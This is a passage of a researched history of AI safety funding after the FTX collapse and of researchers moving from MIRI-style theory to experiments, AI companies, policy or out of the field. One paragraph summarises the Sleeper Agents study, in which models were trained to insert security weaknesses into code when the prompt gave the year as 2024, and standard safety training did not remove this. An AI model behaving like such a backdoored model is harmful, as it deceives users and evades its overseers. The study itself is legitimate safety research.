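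Larsen later joined the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop. In July 2026 he was still working on a plan to slow AI development massively (Larsen, 2026, *Plan A*). But he has also directed $40,000 of grant money to an independent theorist working on alignment. He wrote that the research would probably fail, but that it was cheap and would matter a great deal if it worked, and that few people were still thinking seriously about how to solve alignment.

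## The FTX collapse and the loss of grant money

The FTX Future Fund, one of the largest funders of AI safety, closed within a week of the post on buying time. It had been open for less than nine months, but it had financed many people who were new to the field or working on their own. Its closure forced some of them to change their plans whatever they thought about the prospects for alignment, so it is hard to tell from a person's career alone whether pessimism or lack of money caused a move.

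### What the Future Fund paid for

At 20, Sam Bankman-Fried set out to make as much money as he could and give it away. He worked as a trader and then founded FTX. His foundation opened the Future Fund at the end of February 2022. *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) said the team planned to give at least $100 million that year and could in principle give up to $1 billion. The fund's interests included AI safety, pandemics, economic growth and relations between great powers.

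The team wanted to find out quickly which ways of giving money worked at a large scale. An open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund accepted 69. It also gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to spend on projects they knew about. Staff checked the regrantors' choices mainly for conflicts of interest and possible harm, and usually approved them within 72 hours. Staff also picked a few large grants themselves.

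By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them and about $20 million, or 15% of the money. Regrantors had chosen 60 of the 76. The fund did not publish the sizes of the AI regrants separately, but about two thirds of regrants across all causes were for less than $50,000, an amount that could support one person for some months. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow’s Mite*, an account by someone who received a regrant, confirms that the programme paid for many independent AI safety researchers.

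The fund spent about $32 million on AI safety between February and August 2022, according to a count from its grants database. The largest example is a $5 million grant to Ought, a non-profit, for an AI research assistant called Elicit. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, received $1.5 million for alignment theory. The fund gave smaller sums to a training programme called ML Safety Scholars ($490,000), to Grace's group AI Impacts for a survey of machine learning researchers ($250,000), and for prizes for work on making image-recognition systems harder to fool ($30,000).

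### The collapse and the threat of clawbacks

In early November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the exchange could not pay them. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants, that they had fundamental questions about the honesty of the business that financed the fund, and that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

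Some grantees were still waiting for money the fund had promised them. Those with a binding agreement could file a claim against FTX, but they would have to wait with its other creditors, and nobody knew whether any money would be left. Grantees who already had their money worried that they might have to give it back.

A clawback is the recovery of past payments by a bankruptcy estate, which gathers a failed company's assets and divides them among its creditors. *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022), which Open Philanthropy's managing counsel wrote in the first days after FTX's bankruptcy filing, describes two legal routes to a clawback. The easier one covers payments made in the 90 days before the filing, in this case from about 11 August. It exists to stop a company that is about to fail from choosing who gets paid. The estate does not have to show that anyone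 meant to cheat the creditors, so the most recent grants were the most exposed.

The second route covers transfers made in the two years before the bankruptcy, or longer under some state laws. The estate has to argue that the company moved money out of creditors' reach or gave it away without getting fair value. Such claims are harder to prove and less common, but they can succeed against a recipient who knew nothing of the wrongdoing. A charity is in a weak position because the good it does with a grant does not restore money to the donor's creditors. The Future Fund had opened only in February, so all its grants fell within the two years.

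The counsel expected the estate to seek repayment of at least part of the money from the last 90 days. Readers disagreed about how much this mattered. One had spoken to lawyers who apparently thought such claims very unlikely to apply to the fund's grantees. Another pointed out that a letter demanding repayment costs almost nothing to send, so receiving one would not show that the estate expected to win. Nobody could settle the question in November 2022, so grantees had to decide whether to spend the money without knowing if they would have to repay it.

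In *Funding from FTX* (2022), the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, said that its $1.25 million grant morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and that it would set the money aside. It could do so because it had spent little of the grant and had other supporters willing to fill the gap. It acknowledged that deciding what to do was harder for organisations that had spent their grants on projects they would not otherwise have started. In 2024 ARC returned the money, less its legal and administrative costs.

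Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, was in a harder position because it had already spent its FTX money or committed it in contracts, much of it for a building renovation. It had run out of money by early 2023 and stayed in debt until about the third quarter. It asked its two biggest funders for money to return to the creditors, and one of them, Open Philanthropy, declined.

The estate mostly pursued large recipients. *FTX Examiner Report*, a note on the findings of an examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court in 2024, says that the estate's lawyers listed more than 1,200 charitable donations and worked down from the largest. They had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing any of them. They concluded that the smallest donations would cost more to recover than they were worth, but Open Philanthropy's lawyers knew of many recipients of less than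 $50,000 who had received letters.

Only part of the $70 million was related to AI. Stanford University promised to return $5.5 million that had gone mostly to work on pandemics, according to Blockworks' *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M*. The American arm of Effective Ventures, a charity that then housed several effective altruist organisations, agreed to return about $22 million. About $750,000 of that was for the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants for AI safety and other causes. The estate also wanted to examine $6.5 million in payments to the Center for AI Safety, as Cointelegraph reported in *FTX probes $6.5M in payments to AI safety group amid clawback crusade*.

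Most people with small grants probably kept the money in the end. But for at least a year they did not know whether they could, and some would have been unwise to spend it in the meantime. For many of them, the larger loss was the next grant, which nobody was going to make now.

### How much money AI safety lost

The $32 million covers only five or six months. If the Future Fund had kept up that pace for a full year, the total would have been $64 million to $77 million. Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $30 million, so the Future Fund might have roughly matched their combined total.

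Several facts cast doubt on the scaled-up figure. The open call was a single event, and the fund had no plans to repeat it soon. The regranting programme was a trial due to end in the autumn. One grant, to Ought, made up almost a sixth of the total. Some grants would have paid for several years of work, and FTX may never have paid others in full. However, the fund was not slowing down. It had made about $20 million in AI grants by mid-June and about $12 million more by August.

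Another estimate starts from what people had expected. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, a survey from October 2023, estimates that funding across all causes was several hundred million dollars a year lower than people had expected a year earlier. If AI had kept its 15% share, a loss of $300 million a year would have meant $45 million less for AI safety. Both methods are very rough, but they suggest that the field lost tens of millions of dollars a year in expected funding.

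The loss of expected money matters because people had already acted on the expectation. In a July 2023 comment, one researcher wrote that FTX had a lot of money and a low bar for giving it out, which led to more projects and encouraged more people to join the field. When the fund disappeared, the newcomers applied to the remaining funders. The researcher thought that some of the work FTX paid for probably should not have been funded, but that some of it was good work by people who lacked the connections or proposal-writing skills to get grants elsewhere.

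### Anthropic's shares and the safety of company jobs

FTX also invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, more than 15 times what the Future Fund is known to have spent on AI safety. FTX received shares in return, and Anthropic could spend the money on anything its business needed, including training larger models. Adding the investment to the grants would therefore greatly overstate how much safety research FTX supported.

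Anthropic kept the money after the collapse. The FTX estate now owned the shares and had little reason to undo the purchase, because their value had risen. It sold them in two batches in 2024, for about $884 million and $452 million. The proceeds helped it repay most customers the November 2022 value of their accounts, with interest. Anthropic had meanwhile raised billions from other investors, and Amazon alone had agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion.

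Safety researchers at the other companies were also well protected. OpenAI had Microsoft's money, DeepMind had Google's, and Conjecture, a London start-up, had raised $25 million from investors. None of the four companies' safety spending depended on FTX continuing to give, and a rough estimate for 2023 puts that spending at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate multiplies the size of each company's safety team by the cost of employing a researcher.

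Independent researchers had no such protection. They relied on short grants, and regrantors had been one of the quickest sources of them. The collapse therefore probably hurt independent researchers more than company teams, although nobody appears to have counted how many had to stop. It also made company jobs relatively more attractive, so an independent theorist who took one in 2023 may have done so either because they had lost faith in theory or because they needed a salary.

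Established non-profits did better than individuals but worse than companies. ARC replaced its grant easily, while Lightcone went into debt. In July 2023, people from FAR AI, a safety research organisation, and the Center for AI Safety said publicly that their organisations could use more money.

No published breakdown shows whether theory lost more money than experimental work. Among the named grantees, Levine was doing theory, Ought was building a product, ARC did theory and tested models, and ML Safety Scholars trained beginners. An organisation's size and access to other donors seem to have mattered more than its subject. Agent foundations may still have lost more than its share, because individuals and very small groups did so much of the work. MIRI was an exception because it had reserves, including large cryptocurrency donations from 2021.

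### Open Philanthropy's higher bar

Open Philanthropy was the only remaining funder large enough to replace much of the money. It invited applications from Future Fund grantees who had not received their promised money, and from those who wanted to set their grants aside for FTX's creditors. It warned the second group not to assume it would reimburse them. It eventually gave $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers, and listed its emergency grants to organisations separately.

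At the same time, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to what it called longtermist work, meaning AI safety, protection against pandemics, and the growth of the effective altruism community. It continued to honour existing commitments and make some urgent grants. The pause was supposed to last about a month, while staff worked out how much more selective they had to be.

Open Philanthropy set a new bar for longtermist grants by ranking nearly all those it had made over the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders. It then calculated how much it could spend each year if the money had to last between 20 and 50 years, and used that to set the cutoff in the ranking. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023) reports that about 40% of Open Philanthropy's own past spending would have passed the new bar outright, and another 30% would have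 passed under certain conditions, such as taking little time to investigate. Open Philanthropy's best single estimate was that 55% would have qualified.

Open Philanthropy still expected to spend the same amount or more in the coming years, rather than 45% less, because so many good projects now had no other funder. Under the higher bar, a project that would have received money in early 2022 might lose out in 2023 to a better one that FTX had previously supported.

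FTX was only one reason for the change. According to Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (2023), an annual review by Open Philanthropy's chief executive, the organization's available assets lost almost half their value in 2022. Moskovitz's fortune had shrunk as shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, fell sharply. More people were also seeking grants. Open Philanthropy would therefore have had to become more selective even if FTX had survived. Open Philanthropy did not mention pessimism about alignment as a reason, and its funding bar applied to pandemic work as well as to AI.

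### The shortage of 2023

Small grants became especially scarce. The Long-Term Future Fund was the main place for individuals to apply. In 2022 it made 135 AI safety grants averaging $38,000, while Open Philanthropy made 53 averaging $1.3 million. The fund's managers worked part-time, and by the summer of 2023 they included Habryka and a guest manager, Larsen.

This fund also raised its standard for grants after November 2022. EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023), a report by its parent organisation, calculates that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund made earlier in 2022. The fund was still spending about $1 million a month, and it had $992,870 left on 3 July 2023.

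Linch (2023), a manager of the fund who had objected to buying time the year before, explained why the fund was short of money. Donations had fallen, partly because of FTX and partly because technology shares and cryptocurrencies had done badly. The fund was also receiving many good applications, many of them from people who had just finished the MATS programme and wanted to continue their research. Open Philanthropy, which had provided at least 40% of the fund's money in 2022, had stopped giving it a guaranteed sum, and both sides wanted the fund to become more independent. For six months Open Philanthropy would instead add $2 to every $1 that other people gave, up to $3.5 million.

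*Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* gives the fund's gap as $450,000 a month. Linch set a target of $1 million in grants a month, or $6 million over six months. By mid-September, donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million, which matching raised to $3.3 million. The monthly gap is the remaining $2.7 million divided by six.

That figure is the shortfall from a target, not a monthly loss of $450,000. In September, Linch thought the fund was no longer very short of money for the next six months, although it could still make good use of more. EA Funds (2023) reported that donors had used up the whole match by 21 December. To do so, they must have given at least $1.75 million, which brings the total with the match to at least $5.25 million. Most of the gap had therefore closed by the end of the year, but too late for applicants who had needed an answer in the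 summer.

Wentworth, who was living on a grant from the same fund, brought the shortage to wider attention in July with *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023). He wrote that for several years grantmakers had told him they had money left over after funding every project they found promising, but that this had reversed in the previous month or two. He had heard, for example, that Lightspeed Grants, a new funder with about $5 million to give, had received far more promising applications than it could fund. He stressed that he was passing on what grantmakers had told him in casual conversation.

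Wentworth also thought that field-building grants, which pay to recruit and train people, made sense when there was money to spare and new people could put it to use. He thought they made a lot less sense once there was too little money for existing researchers. A funder who agreed would have moved money out of field-building in 2023, the opposite of what the pessimists' call for more and better researchers implied.

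Some readers of the post doubted that money was the problem. One had heard from Open Philanthropy's staff that they had too few people to assess applications quickly enough. This was plausible, since in September 2023 Ajeya Cotra was its only grantmaker who worked mainly on technical AI safety. Another reader replied that an organisation with plenty of money does not raise its bar for funding. Both may have been right, since Open Philanthropy had set its bar to make its money last for decades and could also have lacked the staff to find every project that cleared it.

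A grant of $10,000 can take nearly as much work to assess as one of $1 million, so funders who are short of staff have a reason to make large grants to organisations rather than small ones to individuals. One commenter suspected that a well-known organisation could get $1 million from Open Philanthropy more easily than an unknown researcher could get $10,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. Another thought the important difference was whether grantmakers already knew the applicant.

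The Future Fund had meant its regrantors to solve this problem by finding people the big funders did not know. Their replacements had much less money. Five new grantmakers started in 2023, and the four whose budgets are known planned to give a total of $8.5 million to $9.7 million, some of it for causes other than AI and some from donors who were already active. The Future Fund had set aside more than $100 million for its regranting trial alone.

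### Funding since the collapse

Public grant records show how much the main charitable funders of AI safety gave each year. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 70 | 46 | 64 |
| Future Fund | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 7 | 30 | 13 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 114 | 80 | 81 |

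The total fell by about 30%, or $34 million, in 2023. The drop is almost the same as the amount the Future Fund had given, but this is partly a coincidence, because Open Philanthropy's spending fell by $24 million while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rose by $23 million.

None of these yearly changes is very reliable. Open Philanthropy often makes large multi-year grants, and the full amount counts towards the year they are made. The 2022 figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund comes from an earlier version of the same count, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. The fund's 2023 figure includes Lightspeed Grants and looks high, since that earlier version found only $13 million for AI safety in the first of the year's two rounds. It is safer to conclude that charitable funding fell noticeably after 2022 and had not fully recovered by 2024.

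New sources made up much of the difference. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation provided about $10 million, OpenAI about $10 million, the Future of Life Institute about $5 million and smaller funds a few million. These brought the 2024 total to about $111 million. The Future of Life Institute could in principle have given much more, because in 2021 it had received a cryptocurrency donation nominally worth $665 million.

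The new donors had their own preferences. OpenAI funded subjects such as interpretability and ways of supervising models more capable than their supervisors. The National Science Foundation wanted better methods of testing and monitoring machine learning systems. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a $10 million fund, mainly for evaluating models and attacking them to find their weaknesses. Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, seems to have prioritized AI governance from July 2023. Even a researcher who was hopeful about mathematical theory would have found more money available for experiments or policy.

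Governments soon had more to spend than any of these funders. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which later became the AI Security Institute. This was more than the three surviving charitable funders in the table gave to AI safety in all of 2023. ChatGPT and the political interest that followed probably influenced this decision much more than the essays of 2022 did.

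Open Philanthropy's finances also recovered. Berger reported in early 2024 that its annual giving across all causes had nearly doubled in two years, to more than $750 million. Later that year its main donors decided to stop funding a handful of small areas, but Open Philanthropy expected their total giving to keep increasing. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them, more than the Future Fund had given to the whole field. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute launched a £15 million grant programme for alignment research, which invited work in subjects including complexity theory and game theory.

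## Researchers who moved to experiments and AI companies, and those who left

Some of the researchers who moved away from theory had secure funding, so lack of money does not explain every move. In September 2022, two months before FTX collapsed, three junior researchers began a project at MIRI on the sharp left turn, the point at which Soares expected an AI's abilities to outrun its alignment. A year later, one had turned to experiments, another was considering leaving technical work for politics, and the third was still doing theory. We know their reasons better than most people's because they discussed the project in public.

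### A year of theory at MIRI

The three were Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Thomas Kwa. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined them from MATS in about January 2023, and Jeremy Gillen in May. Kwa looks back on the year in *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (2023), a dialogue with Bird Concept and Raemon, two members of the LessWrong team who write under pen names. Several of his teammates and Soares added their views.

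Hebbar had asked Soares to mentor him and some friends. Soares recalled being happy to give them money but reluctant to give them much of his attention. They agreed that he would talk with the team for about four hours a day, one week in every six. Kwa joined because he admired Hebbar and thought the collaboration had a small chance of achieving something very large. He thought that perhaps everyone else was studying intelligence the wrong way and the team could do it properly.

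According to Barnett, they started by asking how the sharp left turn would break existing alignment proposals and whether anyone could fix them. They considered eventually writing an equivalent of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper that gave the field its standard account of how training could produce an AI with its own goals. They never wrote it. While trying to understand why Soares expected the turn, they moved on to studying how an idealised goal-directed agent would think.

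In one piece of this work, Gillen wanted the simplest possible model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. An agent with the goal of making diamonds might later replace its everyday idea of a diamond with a theory of atoms. Something has to connect the old idea to the new theory, or the goal no longer refers to anything. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning, provides no such connection because it treats every hypothesis about the world as a separate program. Gillen instead used a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. His agent could replace one part of the network with a more detailed version, at least sometimes without changing the goal.

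Barnett then pointed out that this agent could not plan to gather evidence. To do that, it would have to predict how it would plan once it had the evidence, so its model of the world would have to include its own future planning. The team had run into the central difficulty of embedded agency. They patched the agent, worked through small examples on paper, found where it broke and patched it again. Gillen said this taught him a lot but led to no insights that were new to others. The work gave him more respect for MIRI's earlier research on how an agent can reason about a smarter one and how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

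### What Kwa thought went wrong

Kwa was underwhelmed by what the team produced. They would usually study a problem, decide it was intractable or not what they wanted, and drop it after a few days or months. He thought they learned very little from these failures. The project had too few concrete problems and no clear account of how its results would make AI safer, so he could not tell whether they were making progress. He noticed the shortage of concrete problems around March 2023 and cut his hours to a quarter.

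Soares was trying to teach them a method for resolving confusion. A researcher finds two conflicting intuitions, one that something is possible and one that it is impossible, then works through cases and tries to prove theorems until the conflict goes away. In one exercise, the team considered a driver who passes a cliff on the way to work and feels that they could have swerved off it, although in a deterministic universe they could not have. Kwa thought the conflict was only a confusion about the word "could". He became better at analysing such conflicts but never learned how to find fruitful ones.

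The team was also very inexperienced. Barnett had a master's degree in physics, and none of the others had more than a year and a half of research experience. Kwa found Soares hard to talk to, because Soares used unfamiliar concepts and odd analogies and looked visibly distressed when he thought someone was mistaken. So Kwa kept many disagreements to himself. He once asked which other projects Soares would approve of, then worked on two of them on and off for months before finding out that Soares had never been very excited about either. Soares remembered telling him to go ahead if he thought he could learn something. Soares said that if he had seen a way to solve alignment with experiments on a small language model, he would have been doing them.

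Secrecy made matters worse. Soares did not tell the team most of his detailed ideas, because he thought they might also help companies build more capable AI. The members avoided sharing what he did tell them without asking him first. Since their own ideas grew out of his, they would have needed a long discussion before sharing almost anything. Soares later said he had left such decisions to Hebbar's judgement, but might not have made this clear to everyone.

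In a comment on the dialogue, Kwa tried to estimate the danger they had been guarding against. He gave Soares's way of thinking a 15% chance of being useful to AI developers, and a 15% to 50% chance of spreading to them if it was. Multiplying these gives a risk of roughly 2% to 8%. He had earlier put the first figure at 45%, which would make the risk 7% to 23%. The harm from secrecy was clearer, because it delayed outside criticism. When the team finally described its work to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, he raised so many problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier.

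His teammates were more positive. Gillen had learned more in the previous six months than in any other period of his life, although he agreed that the project had failed if judged by whether it had solved any part of alignment. He found Kwa's complaint about concrete problems odd, because much of what they were there to learn was how to turn vague problems into concrete ones. Hebbar did not share the complaint either. He was still working on an idea from late June that he would not have had without Soares. Barnett was disappointed with the results and thought the team had wasted months on things Soares did not consider promising, but he felt much better able to see how an alignment proposal would fail.

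The project is weak evidence about whether agent foundations can succeed, because half a dozen beginners worked on it for at most a year, with a mentor who had not wanted to spend much time on them. It is better evidence that beginners should not start with agent foundations, which is close to what Kwa concluded. He still thought it was important to make an agent reliably pursue a chosen goal, but doubted that this was tractable for now. An agent that can think about its own thinking might rewrite all its concepts, or invent a moral philosophy that changes its priorities, and he saw too many such possibilities to deal with them all in advance.

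### Theory or data first

Kwa also questioned whether early conceptual work deserved many resources. In the 1940s and 1950s, he wrote, people tried to work out the basic mysteries of life from first principles. The mathematician John von Neumann got as far as reasoning that organisms must pass on hereditary information in digital form. But it took X-ray data to reveal the structure of DNA, and Kwa thought that nearly all progress in biochemistry since then had come from experiments. Neuroscientists had told him that a scanner able to measure every neuron would transform their field. Researchers can already measure every neuron in an artificial network, so he expected more from experiments on these networks than from theory.

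A reader who had studied neuroscience replied that the field's history suggested the opposite. The reader argued that a century of increasingly fine measurements had produced little understanding of the brain, because researchers need at least a rough theory to know which facts to collect. The reader also thought Kwa had left out an important part of the DNA story. In a 1944 book, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger argued that hereditary material must be stable like a crystal, but must not repeat like an ordinary crystal, or it could not hold varied information. The discoverers of DNA's structure credited him with ideas that guided their search.

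Kwa agreed that this was important context, and it changed his mind about a similar claim he had made about relativity. He suggested that conceptual work helps most when a science is young and experiments help most once it is mature, but he was not sure what this implied for AI. The DNA story gives some support for both kinds of work. Schrödinger helped people know what kind of molecule to look for, but he could not have told them its structure.

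In September 2023 the team members had very different plans. Gillen meant to keep working on the vague problems because so few others did, and to practise on easier ones to test whether he was good enough to continue. Larsen had already gone into policy. Barnett came closest to giving pessimism as a reason to leave technical research. He was wondering whether, if MIRI was right about alignment, the technical side was too hard and he should "just do communications and politics instead".

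Kwa wanted projects with better feedback, and was most excited about interpretability and about AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work safely from models that may be misaligned. According to his METR staff biography, he did interpretability research through MATS and then joined METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. In 2025 he was first author of METR's study of how long a software task AI can complete. The researchers timed skilled people on tasks lasting from a few seconds to many hours, gave the same tasks to AI models, and calculated how each model's success rate fell as the tasks got longer. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. The researchers found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

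This work gave Kwa the concrete problems he had lacked at MIRI. It is also very different from the problem he started with, because a time horizon measures how capable a model is, not whether its goals are the ones its developers intended.

### Hubinger and Christiano

Evan Hubinger left MIRI for Anthropic in January 2023, after three years as a researcher there. In *Why I'm joining Anthropic* (Hubinger, 2023), he told readers not to assume that he had anything against MIRI, that he would stop doing theory, or that his beliefs about AI safety had substantially changed. He wrote that he was moving because "things are heating up". He thought large language models were becoming quite frightening and that being closer to them would improve both his experiments and his theory. He planned to divide his time between the two.

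Hubinger was already pessimistic, so the arrival of models worth studying explains the timing of his move better than pessimism alone. But his pessimism did affect how he judged Anthropic, because when a good outcome is unlikely, a gamble that could help a great deal may be better than a safe plan that will probably fail. Anthropic's gamble was to build some of the most advanced models so that it could do safety research on them and influence other companies. Hubinger thought this was reasonable but was quite uncertain.

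Hubinger became head of alignment stress-testing at Anthropic. In January 2024 he announced a paper called *Sleeper Agents*. *Sleeper Agents* describes language models trained to behave deceptively. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted weaknesses if the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Christiano had argued in 2022 that researchers could study alignment failures in this way, by building small examples of them.

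Christiano's career does not always fit a story about people abandoning theory, because he supported evaluation while ARC continued to do theory. METR grew out of the project in which Beth Barnes was developing tests for dangerous models. According to an early version of METR's website, ARC housed the project and Christiano advised it, but it was largely separate from ARC's other work.

In April 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that Christiano would be head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, where he would design and run tests of the most advanced models, mainly for capabilities that might threaten national security. By then he had moved much further from theory, but on his website he now describes himself as ARC's executive director again, and as an adviser to the government centre that succeeded the institute. ARC is developing ways to analyse neural networks from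 the inside.

Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Christiano also returned to OpenAI, where he had led alignment research from 2017 to 2021. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, gave him a seat on its board and on the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI. Christiano said that AI capabilities had advanced very rapidly in the past year and that alignment remained a difficult technical problem. This explains why he thought the committee mattered, but not why he had gone into government two years earlier. He had long been more hopeful than Yudkowsky about ordinary policy, so he could have wanted to work on testing models for the government without losing faith in alignment research.

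### The 2023 case for experiments

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked for the Future Fund until its team resigned, made the case for experiments much more bluntly in the spring of 2023. He estimated that at least 100,000 people worldwide researched machine learning, compared with 300 who researched alignment, and that OpenAI had only about seven people working on how to align superhuman systems. He also thought most of the 300 were doing the wrong things.

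His main argument against theory was that nearly all progress in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had come from experiments, often with crude tricks that people found by intuition. He expected alignment to work the same way, so he was sceptical of Christiano's attempt to solve it with mathematical proofs, though he admired Christiano. He was even more sceptical of MIRI's work on decision theory. He also criticised some experimental work. He doubted that interpretability researchers could reverse-engineer a very advanced model in time, and he thought the AI companies' main plan, to improve current training methods step by step and get AI to help with the research, was far too unambitious to be anyone's first choice.

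Aschenbrenner was optimistic that alignment could be solved. Like Christiano, he thought the failures so far proved little, since the same effort would not have been enough to build GPT-4. He wanted projects costing billions of dollars, staffed by the best machine learning researchers. Readers could therefore finish his essay wanting to leave theory without sharing Yudkowsky's pessimism. One reader, who wanted more effort to go into slowing AI down, objected that nobody had shown alignment to be possible and that promising a solution might encourage companies to press ahead.

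One weakness of the comparison with deep learning is that someone trying to make a model more capable can usually see whether a trick has worked, while alignment researchers may not be able to see whether their techniques have. Aschenbrenner himself stressed that people will not be able to judge the work of superhuman models reliably. He proposed designing experiments that recreate this difficulty with current models, and he praised a recent paper that tried to detect whether a model was being honest without using any human judgements of its answers. Researchers can check such a method on questions people can answer and hope that it also works on questions they can't. Yudkowsky objected to relying on tests of weaker systems because it may not.

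Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, gave newcomers a different reason to choose experiments. He thought it mattered far more whether a person was a great or a mediocre fit for a job than which of the main kinds of AI safety work they chose. He said the best way for newcomers to test their fit was to do concrete projects that quickly showed whether they were making progress. Beginners needed only first-year university mathematics and some programming skill to start experimenting with neural networks, and could learn the rest as they went. He warned them against purely conceptual research, which he said they should assume was useless until someone turned it into code or theorems. They should also assume that they would have to do this themselves.

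Ngo still counted theory among the three most promising kinds of alignment research. He doubted that any existing programme would fully succeed, but thought even partial success could matter a great deal because the problems were fundamental. The work seemed to require exceptional mathematical ability, a deep knowledge of machine learning and good philosophical judgement. Few people starting out have all of these, so a newcomer could take his advice to do experimental work and still think theory was worth funding.

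### The objection to working inside AI companies

A researcher who wants to study the most advanced models has a strong reason to work for a company that builds them. Hubinger admitted that Anthropic's work to make its models more capable was certainly harmful in some ways, for instance because it increased competition between companies. He gave the company credit for keeping much of this work unpublished.

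Habryka was more critical. *Anthropic* (2023), a page of notes by the software designer Andy Matuschak, records Habryka's view that Anthropic's plan depended on trusting its leaders to be more careful than others once AI became dangerous. Habryka had not been able to judge the character of FTX's leaders, and thought he was only slightly better able to judge Anthropic's. If they were not trustworthy, he said, the company was just another competitor in an arms race. In April 2023, five months after FTX's collapse, this was an obvious comparison for people who had just misjudged another ambitious company with ties to effective altruism. The comparison is a reason for caution about Anthropic, but it is not evidence of wrongdoing there.

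In the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues, Kwa offered a way to think about research that improves alignment but also makes AI more capable, which brings AGI closer. Suppose, to put made-up numbers on his idea, that AGI arrives after 10 units of progress in capabilities, and that some research adds one unit of capability for every unit of alignment. If alignment takes 5 units, this research succeeds in time. If it takes 20, AGI arrives when the work is only half done. Research that adds a quarter of a unit of capability for each unit of alignment would still succeed in that case, unless other people reached AGI first.

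On this view, someone who thinks alignment is very hard should be more reluctant to join an AI company than someone who thinks it is fairly easy. Hubinger was pessimistic but joined Anthropic anyway, for reasons that Kwa's diagram leaves out. So two equally pessimistic people can disagree about whether to work there.

Public statements probably make pay look less important than it was, because people seldom say that they changed jobs for the money. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025, discussed how pay might affect his judgement in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), but did not give it as his reason for moving. He would own shares in Anthropic, and planned to arrange his life so that he could comfortably afford to leave or to see them lose their value. He still saw some risk that they would distort his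 incentives. One reader thought he should not have accepted shares, since his work on how Claude should behave might one day lead him to conclude that training or releasing a model was unsafe.

### Leaving the field

Kwa and Hubinger left MIRI but stayed in AI safety. Others left the field or never managed to get into it. These people have less reason than those who stayed to explain themselves on an alignment forum, so the few public accounts can show why some people left but not how common each reason was.

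In a November 2022 comment on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* (2022), one man described giving up on alignment research. He said he had not been good enough to succeed and wished he had stopped sooner. He now had a relaxed, well-paid job in practical machine learning and was glad to be out. He thought that encouraging too many people to enter AI safety would make more of them suffer as he had. He clearly left in distress, but he blamed his own ability and did not say that he had lost hope for humanity.

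Clear cases of people leaving only because the money ran out are harder to find. In the same discussion, days after FTX's collapse, another commenter worried that a computer science student who wanted to work on alignment might not find a job, and that the field might permanently lose them to a big technology company. The commenter did not report that anyone had already left.

One former cybersecurity worker's experience shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of money from those of competition. This person quit their job in autumn 2022 and accepted a Long-Term Future Fund grant to spend a year learning to do alignment research. Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the obscure field they had wanted to join became famous. They later wrote that safety organisations usually reported 400 to 700 applicants for each job. They had done some temporary work for an underfunded organisation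 and reached the last round of interviews at large companies, but still had no permanent job and kept wondering whether to give up.

Kwa suggested that most junior people in this position would do better to take an ordinary AI job for a few years, because safety research was crowded and mentors and grants were scarce. He estimated that about ten times as many people worked on making AI more capable as on alignment, so one more person working on capabilities had a much smaller effect. By his reckoning, a year of that work would undo only about 10% of the good done by a later year of alignment research. He advised against joining companies that were trying to build AGI and took safety lightly. One reader replied that people underestimate how much their surroundings change their beliefs, and described someone who had disliked advertising, came to like it more while working at Google, and disliked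 it again after leaving.

A Canadian software developer tried to enter AI governance instead. Alarmed by AI since 2019 and burned out from programming by early 2023, the developer took a master's degree in international affairs and wrote a thesis on how states could prepare for AI crises. They hoped to help researchers and policymakers understand one another. After graduating, they applied for every government job that seemed related to technology policy, and to every organisation that had openings and a connection to a major international report on AI safety. They got no interviews, and gave up in 2026, a year after their last government placement. They blamed the small number of jobs and their own lack of policy experience. Concern about AI had drawn both this developer and the cybersecurity worker to the field, and pessimism about alignment did not drive either of them away.

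### The dispute over burnout and belonging

The man who was glad to have left was replying to a student who had posted *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* on 13 November 2022 under the pen name sudo. The student had been taking alignment seriously for about a year and was dropping out of Stanford to work on it. They had recently cried at the thought that AI would destroy everything, and a few days later they read the post by Larsen and his co-authors on buying time.

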